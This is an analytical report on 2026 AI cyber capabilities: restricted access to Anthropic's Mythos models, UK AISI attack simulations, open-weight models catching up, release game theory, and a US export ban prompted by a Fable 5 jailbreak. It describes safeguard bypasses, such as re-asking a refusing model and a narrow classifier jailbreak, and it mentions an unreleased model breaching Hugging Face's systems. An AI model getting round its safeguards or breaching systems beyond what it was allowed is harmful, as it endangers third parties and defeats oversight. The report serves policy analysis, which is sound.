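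Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. But a team could now find many more of them in a short time. The quality of reports had also improved. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-written bug reports mostly as plausible-looking rubbish that took maintainers time to reject.

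Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, around 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Anthropic published these figures in an update on 22 May and said the programme had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

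Anthropic said it could not publish full details of its partners' findings until people had installed the fixes, so the total rests largely on statements by the company and its partners. It gave more detail about a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, up to 22 May 2026 | Number |
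|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Assessed and real | 1,587 |
| Assessed and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real, and about six in ten were as serious as the model had estimated. Six independent security firms did most of the checking. Anthropic projected from these results that the search had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection assumes the unchecked flaws would prove real and serious at the same rates as the checked ones, which made up fewer than a third of the total. The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked, whose only severity rating came from the model.

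Only about one in seven of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and it was still early in that period. It may also have missed patches that were released without an announcement. But it conceded that the maintainers receiving its reports were already overworked. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. One of the patched flaws, in an encryption library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website.

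Giving more organisations the model would not by itself have fixed this. The shortage of labour was worst in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, so a good deal of defensive work did not require the restricted model.

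OpenAI reported its own results in less detail. It said in April that its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

People in the security industry also disagree about how much these numbers matter. Some security experts told Axios that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, argued in CyberScoop that the damage from a break-in depends on how far the intruder can move afterwards, which patching does not address. His company sells products that limit such movement, but the point is reasonable. The counts measure repairs, and nobody had yet shown how many attacks those repairs prevented.

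### Governments and banks, inside and outside

Britain got access for testing. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, for evaluation. At launch, however, OpenAI was not offering the model to US government agencies for their own use, although talks were under way.

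The European Union's access differed by developer. On 11 May, OpenAI said it planned to give the European Commission's AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). The limited preview would also be open to vetted European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities. European companies already using GPT-5.5 included Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the Spanish bank BBVA, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

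Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Quartz that its talks with Anthropic were at "a different stage". eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026) reported that European finance officials were pressing Anthropic to let local organisations use Mythos. In early May, the company declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

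Regnier said access would let the Commission follow a model's deployment closely and deal with security concerns. This would help the Commission as a regulator, but it would not repair the systems of a bank in Frankfurt.

Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed the complaints by including organisations abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that ENISA was also set to get access, but that the terms were still under negotiation.

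### Developers as gatekeepers

The argument for letting developers choose is strongest in the first few weeks of a new model. Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview and knew what it could do before almost anyone else. Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic's partners were repairing software before the public had heard of the model, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-5.5-Cyber in just over three weeks. A government agency probably could not have designed an application process in that time, let alone run one.

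Developers also control the accounts, which is mainly a reason for them to enforce the restrictions rather than choose the users. Banks enforce sanctions lists they did not write, and an AI company could similarly run accounts for users that a public body selected. The company's knowledge of its model is a better reason to let it choose, though governments often know more about who the attackers are.

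However, developers have money at stake. Glasswing participants become paying customers when their credits run out, and the partners include the three cloud companies that sell Anthropic's models. A security company with the best model also has an advantage over a competitor without it. These incentives are a concern, but they don't show that Anthropic chose its partners for commercial reasons, because almost anyone trying to protect widely used software would have picked Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI had an incentive to admit more people, which also matched its stated principles.

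Neither company had a public mandate to decide who gets access. Their choice of partners affects people who are not customers and cannot vote on it, and a rejected applicant may never learn the reason. Anthropic also knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the people who could fix them. It wanted to report them as fast as possible, and there is no sign that it misused them. Even so, it is dangerous for a private company to keep such a list under rules it wrote itself.

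The most serious objection is that choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect can disadvantage smaller countries. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of its new partners could affect over 100 million people. No EU country has that many inhabitants, so a purely national power grid or health system in an EU country could never reach the figure, however badly its citizens needed the protection. The figure was not a strict threshold, and software shared by many countries could easily exceed it. A company trying to reduce total harm might well choose this way. The German and Polish governments are responsible for their own citizens and would choose differently, but neither had a say.

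Both companies seemed uneasy about choosing who got access. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it continued to decide who got its most permissive model. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, argued that AI developers should not be the only ones to determine what is safe. That argument also served OpenAI's interests with Europeans, whom a competitor had just kept waiting. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind.

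By June, Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access to. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

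## Rival developers reach similar capabilities, April to August 2026

Anthropic forecast that many developers would catch up with Mythos Preview in six to twelve months. OpenAI caught up on one important test within weeks. Its GPT-5.5 model, released in April, succeeded in a simulated attack on a company network as often as the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI had tested first.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

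UK AISI had long used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve something hidden. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a skill in isolation, but a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

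The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about twenty computers in four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

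Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. UK AISI later received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few for a firm ranking, since two equally able models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the only model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Anthropic probably kept a lead, though a smaller one than the publicity around Glasswing suggested.

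The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes their argument, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in several cyber tests, and no disaster followed when OpenAI released it. This is a fair point against the more alarming predictions. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards that blocked many attack requests, so its release didn't test what would happen if anyone could use such a model without safeguards. The release of downloadable models comes closer to testing that.

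### Open-weight models four to seven months behind

In July UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It then counted the months between their release dates and those of closed models with similar scores.

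GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. The institute's headline estimate is therefore a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025.

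The estimate describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model when it was new. UK AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. However, it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

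Other estimates are similar. Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, put the lag at perhaps five to seven months in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of about eight months was based on past trends. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to estimate a lag of four to eight months for AI capabilities in general.

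The institute's other work allows a rough estimate of how much weaker a model is when it lags by a given number of months. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks a bit more than half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind, about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, so open-weight developers had further to catch up than this calculation implies.

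The main reason for caution about the four-to-seven-month figure is that every closed model that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched came out before Mythos Preview. UK AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump of April 2026.

Attackers would still find these models cheap and easy to use. UK AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

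### Kimi K3

On 16 July, a hundred days after the Glasswing announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

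| Model | Released or announced | Runs that finished The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Kimi K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so it fits the lag that UK AISI had just estimated. By then the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's single success shows that it had all the skills needed to finish the attack, but an attacker would have to expect many failures.

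The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3 still scored higher overall than GLM-5.2, with 32% compared with 24%.

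Irregular, a private testing company, reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but records no verified solution on its hardest set of tasks. The Decoder suggested distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible explanation for the gap. If that is right, safeguards on hosted models may also make their offensive skills harder to copy, because a model that refuses to write exploits produces few examples to train on.

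By August, nobody had shown that an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview. But four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones, which only one restricted model could do four months earlier.

### The chance that somebody releases

Suppose that *n* developers have comparable models and that each releases its own with probability *p* during some period. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one releases is

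1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With five developers, each 90% likely to show restraint (*p* = 0.1), the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Over two such periods, it rises to 65%.

Developers do not decide independently, because they read the same test results and watch each other. The American ones also answer to the same government, which asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. The chance of a release would be 10% if all five developers always made the same choice, and 50% if no two ever released in the same period. The 41% figure is therefore near the top of the possible range, and shared pressure from a government could lower the chance considerably.

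Assuming that every developer has the same *p* is probably a worse mistake. If four of the five have a 10% chance of releasing and the fifth, which regularly publishes weights, has a 90% chance, the chance of at least one release is 93%, and the restraint of the other four makes almost no difference. The chance of a release therefore depends mostly on whether the developers who intend to publish have a comparable model yet, and in August the evidence indicated that they didn't.

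The formula also treats all releases alike, whether a developer hosts the model behind safeguards or publishes its weights.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, used the same formula to show that a group can do something harmful even if every member means well. In their model, each agent wants to act only if the act would be good for everyone. None of them knows the act's true value, so each makes an estimate that may be too high or too low. Because any one of them can act alone, the act happens if the most optimistic agent thinks it is a good idea, even if the others disagree.

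In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1, meaning the act is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake rises to about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The average of their estimates gets more accurate as the group grows, but any one agent can still act on its own estimate.

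One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept a small elite in control of nuclear policy.

The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which an agent who could act alone should be less willing to do so. One method is to set a higher bar for acting. In one example, four agents should each act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 1, instead of more than 0. Another method is to let somebody else decide. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), points out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it prefers deference to laws and existing institutions. An agent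 can still disagree with the group as long as it doesn't act on the disagreement.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes that unilateral action is a problem, and notes that the principle's own authors doubted whether the historical record supports it. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program arguably supports the essay's side, since most people who bank online are now better off because strong encryption spread.

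The model only partly fits AI releases. Developers make money from releases, so they are more likely to release than agents who care only about the common good. The value of a release also depends on who makes it and on what is already available, whereas the model assumes that it doesn't matter who acts. OpenAI could reasonably think that releasing GPT-5.5 with safeguards was fine but that publishing its weights would be dangerous. Once one developer has published a comparable model, another developer doing the same adds much less harm. The curse therefore matters most for the first publication of weights at a new level of capability, which nobody can undo.

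### Racing and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a different problem, in which competitors reduce their own precautions to win. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety level *s*, the project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. All the teams mind losing to the same degree, which the paper calls "enmity", *e*. Enmity is 0 if the teams don't care who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

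When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it can afford safety in proportion to its lead. If Δ is the difference in capability between the top two teams, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead but half the enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If its lead is large enough, the leader takes every precaution.

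In this model, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With μ and *e* both at 1 and capabilities public, the chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the chances fall to 50% and 80%, because nobody can tell that a rival is close behind. The model therefore implies that public comparisons like those of UK AISI can increase the risk, although defenders and governments need them.

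These numbers can't be used to estimate the actual risk, because the model assumes a race for a single decisive prize in which all the danger comes from the winner. In 2026 several companies sold competing AI systems at once, and a careless release mainly endangered third parties. This probably makes the incentive to cut precautions stronger than in the model, where a team that causes a disaster gains nothing. The more useful lesson is that a developer with a comfortable lead can hold a system back without losing many customers, while one with a rival a few weeks behind loses customers and delays the capability very little.

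Anthropic's behaviour that spring doesn't fit the model well. GPT-5.5 removed much of Anthropic's lead in April, but the company still kept Mythos Preview from the public and widened access only to selected organisations. One explanation is that Anthropic was selling other AI models. Another is that it valued its reputation for caution, a factor the model leaves out.

### Safety policies that mention competitors

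Both companies' safety policies already accounted for competition from other developers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. But OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

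Before relaxing anything, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning seems to be that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere without restriction, refusing it to everyone protects few people and burdens honest users.

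Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. OpenAI would judge whether its own exception applied, because its leadership makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could also give all the others grounds to lower their standards.

Kimi K3 is a good test of what the clause would permit. Its safeguards did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that a rival had released a risky system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have had more trouble meeting the third condition. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while the best American models did so on about half the flaws, so removing the safeguards from one of those models would have given attackers a capability they could not get from Moonshot. Read strictly, the clause allows a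 developer only to match what is already available.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its whole safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another, Astra, might have reached the threshold for critical cyber capability.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported at the time that the purpose was to avoid slowing development. The argument for such a change is that if a cautious developer stops alone, less cautious ones will lead the field and it will lose its influence over them.

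The new rule looks a lot like the race model turned into company policy, with precautions that depend on the size of the lead. This is a flaw because competition is fiercest when the lead is small, so the commitment lapses just when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Defenders can answer that a promise to pause while rivals continue was never credible, and that an honest weaker promise is better. That is reasonable, but it implies that outsiders should not rely on voluntary pauses.

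Pausing development is different from limiting access, though. Anthropic had weakened its promise about pausing, but in April it still chose to keep its best model off the market. Limiting access is a smaller sacrifice for a developer, because it can keep training its next model.

### How much time the defenders had

If defenders' head start began on 7 April and open-weight developers needed four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, as the lag estimates suggest, it would end roughly between 7 August and 7 November 2026. In that time, defenders have to find flaws and also get users to install the repairs, since nobody is safer until they do.

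The table follows one imaginary flaw through this process as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that defenders find the flaw after a month and take another month to check and report it, and that users need 60 days to install the patch. These are round numbers chosen for the example. The time to write the patch comes from Anthropic's work with open-source projects. The fast case uses the two-week average for a serious flaw, and the slow case uses the full 90 days that Anthropic allows before it publishes the flaw.

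| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | 7 May | 7 May |
| Maintainers receive a checked report | 7 June | 7 June |
| Maintainers release a patch | 21 June | 5 September |
| Users have installed it | 20 August | 4 November |

With a head start of seven months, users are protected in time in both the fast and slow cases, though by only three days in the slow one. With four months, protection comes too late in both, by about two weeks in the fast case and three months in the slow one. The difference between four and seven months is well within the uncertainty about the lag, but it determines whether the work on this flaw protects users in time.

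For many real flaws, the timeline would have started later, because Anthropic still had a backlog of unreported flaws in late May. Each week a flaw waits to be reported delays every later date by a week. Browsers can benefit from a much shorter head start than a power station's control system can, because browsers mostly update themselves, while the station's operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a fix.

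The earliest of the projected end dates passed without an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment of Kimi K3 on 12 August and still placed it well below the leading models. It is less clear whether defenders got the full seven months, because UK AISI's blog had no newer comparison of open-weight cyber skills as of 26 October. Some attackers may not have needed to wait for an open-weight model, since a state could train its own model and a criminal could look for a jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

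### Is it futile for one developer to hold back?

The argument that restricting access was futile is that Anthropic could delay only its own model. OpenAI was selling a comparable model within weeks, open-weight developers were months behind, and with several companies at the frontier, someone was likely to release one. Restricting a model also does little when weaker models can give the same answers, as happened in June with the output reported from Fable 5.

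One company cannot keep a capability scarce for long, but the benefit of restricting it does not end when a rival catches up. Firefox users kept the 271 fixes made with Mythos Preview after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and will keep them when an equally capable model is free to download. The release of GPT-5.5 also did not give attackers an unrestricted equivalent. The two largest holders of this capability were both restricting it, in different ways, and the effect of each company's caution depended partly on the other's.

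Some delays may not be worth having. A delay helps by letting repairs reach users before attackers have the capability, so one shorter than the time needed to make and install those repairs may achieve little. It also leaves defenders outside the programme with weaker tools. That disadvantage was fairly small in the spring of 2026, because they could buy GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 and find plenty of flaws with those. It would be much larger if no comparable public model existed, or if the restriction continued after attackers could download one.

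The delay was probably worthwhile for software that its owners could repair quickly, but its value for other software was doubtful. Anthropic had little power to lengthen the delay, because its end date depended on what Moonshot, DeepSeek and others did. Having more people to check reports and write patches would have been a surer way to benefit from the time available.

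## The United States bars foreign access to two models, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. By June the company thought it had the safeguards it had lacked for Mythos Preview in April.

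In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people developing safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff then spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards, and according to the company nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, although customers disliked this.

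The first complaints were that the safeguards were too strict. The day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the model was refusing harmless questions. Anthropic had warned that this would sometimes happen and said that its classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

### Eighteen days

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, the kind of company-specific order that Commerce had earlier used to stop sales of Nvidia chips. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign person use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks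 foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would have to apply for individual licences and faced penalties if it did not comply.

Anthropic cut off Americans as well because asking each user for a passport would not have been enough to check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many people use a model without logging in to it. They use a sales tool or coding program that a company has built on the model, and the tool passes on their requests. Some requests come from automated agents. Anthropic can see which customer's account a request came from, but it often can't see who is behind it.

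Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale after the shutdown. Some early Glasswing partners also kept access to Mythos Preview, the April model, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Over the weekend, senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington to meet White House officials, according to a person familiar with the company cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions, including many of America's largest companies, got access this way, according to a source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on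 AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). DW noted that the administration did not disclose how it had vetted them.

The second letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for four days selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but nobody could use Fable 5. This makes some sense because officials had approved the users of Mythos 5, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

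Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5 back, so the government still had a say in who used the model after giving up legal control.

### The government's case

The administration did not publish its reasons. Its case comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who by then co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. On 13 June he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to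 a person close to the White House, the partner was Amazon and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials.

According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's post as saying that Amodei refused and that the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly". Sacks said officials wanted Fable 5 back on the market as soon as Anthropic had fixed it.

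If the bypass did what Sacks claimed, the government had good reason to act quickly. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, used the same model, so its safety depended on its safeguards. Officials particularly feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use it. Losing some weeks of access to a needless ban would harm customers less than an attack on a power grid or a bank, which a delay might allow.

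Officials also had reason to take the warning seriously because it came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Amazon stood to lose from a false alarm about Anthropic's main product.

Sacks also wrote that Anthropic had always said safety came first, but had now "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* records that Amodei himself had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the directive. He had also argued that month that the government should be able to block a frontier model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic admits that some jailbreaks will always get through, so somebody has to decide which are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, and the company selling it may not be neutral.

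Officials had few milder ways to act. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the testing process the order called for did not exist yet. That process would also have been voluntary. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) argues that officials were left with emergency controls and private pressure because they had no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies. The administration had tried private pressure first, if Sacks is right about the request to Amodei.

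But the case depends on how much the bypass let users do. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Neither he nor the Commerce Department published evidence for this.

### Anthropic's reply

On the day of the directive, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without any bypass.

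More broadly, Anthropic argued that if the government's standard is that one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, hardly any new model could stay on the market, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

After two weeks of reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said more specifically that its own tests showed Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same, and named eight of them, down to its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

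If this is right, the ban kept very little from anyone. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so Chinese military intelligence could presumably have got the same results without an American model. But Anthropic is reporting on its own tests in a dispute about its own product. Even if the tests were fair, they show only that weaker models can reproduce what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what the same technique might have obtained from Fable 5 with a harder target. Anthropic responds that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos.

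Anthropic also left the exploit code out of its first statement, on 12 June, which mentioned only the finding of flaws. It acknowledged the code on 30 June. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 put exploit development in the high-risk class of requests that the classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic calls the case borderline and the work routine, which is plausible, because security teams often need a working demonstration to prove that a flaw is real. Officials could still reply that the safeguards had let through something they were at least arguably meant to stop.

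Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model, so neither directly answers Sacks's claim that Amodei refused. The two accounts may be compatible. If Amodei thought the finding was trivial, he would probably have declined to withdraw the product from all his customers over it, and officials who thought it was grave would have considered his refusal reckless.

### What outsiders could confirm

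The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that she saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they involved prompts meant to support defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings, apparently Moussouris, calling the government's response "an own goal" if its aim was defence.

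Her account supports Anthropic's claim about what Amazon's researchers had asked for. It doesn't show whether weaker models could have done the same. Someone independent would have to run the prompts on each of them to find out.

An Amazon spokesperson told reporters only that governments often consult the company on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", the demonstrations that security teams use to understand and fix flaws. This matches Anthropic's description of the exploit code fairly well and makes Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon look exaggerated. But a proof of concept can also help an attacker, and Amazon evidently thought the matter worth raising with senior officials.

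CAISI had the access and expertise to judge the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the versions from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary, from a post written to reassure customers, and it describes the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong and still have one bad gap. Still, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which lifted the controls on the day Anthropic published the claim, so misreporting CAISI's opinion would have been a strange risk for Anthropic to take.

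CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, adds that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Officials who had already examined the model were in a good position to check a new jailbreak before acting on it, although Amazon may have told the American government about something the review had missed.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cautioned at the time that nearly everything known about the episode was second-hand, and that many of the sources had an interest in how people understood it. From the available evidence, the jailbreak seems to have been narrow, and to have warranted a fix but not shutting off both models worldwide.

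### The list of 111 organisations

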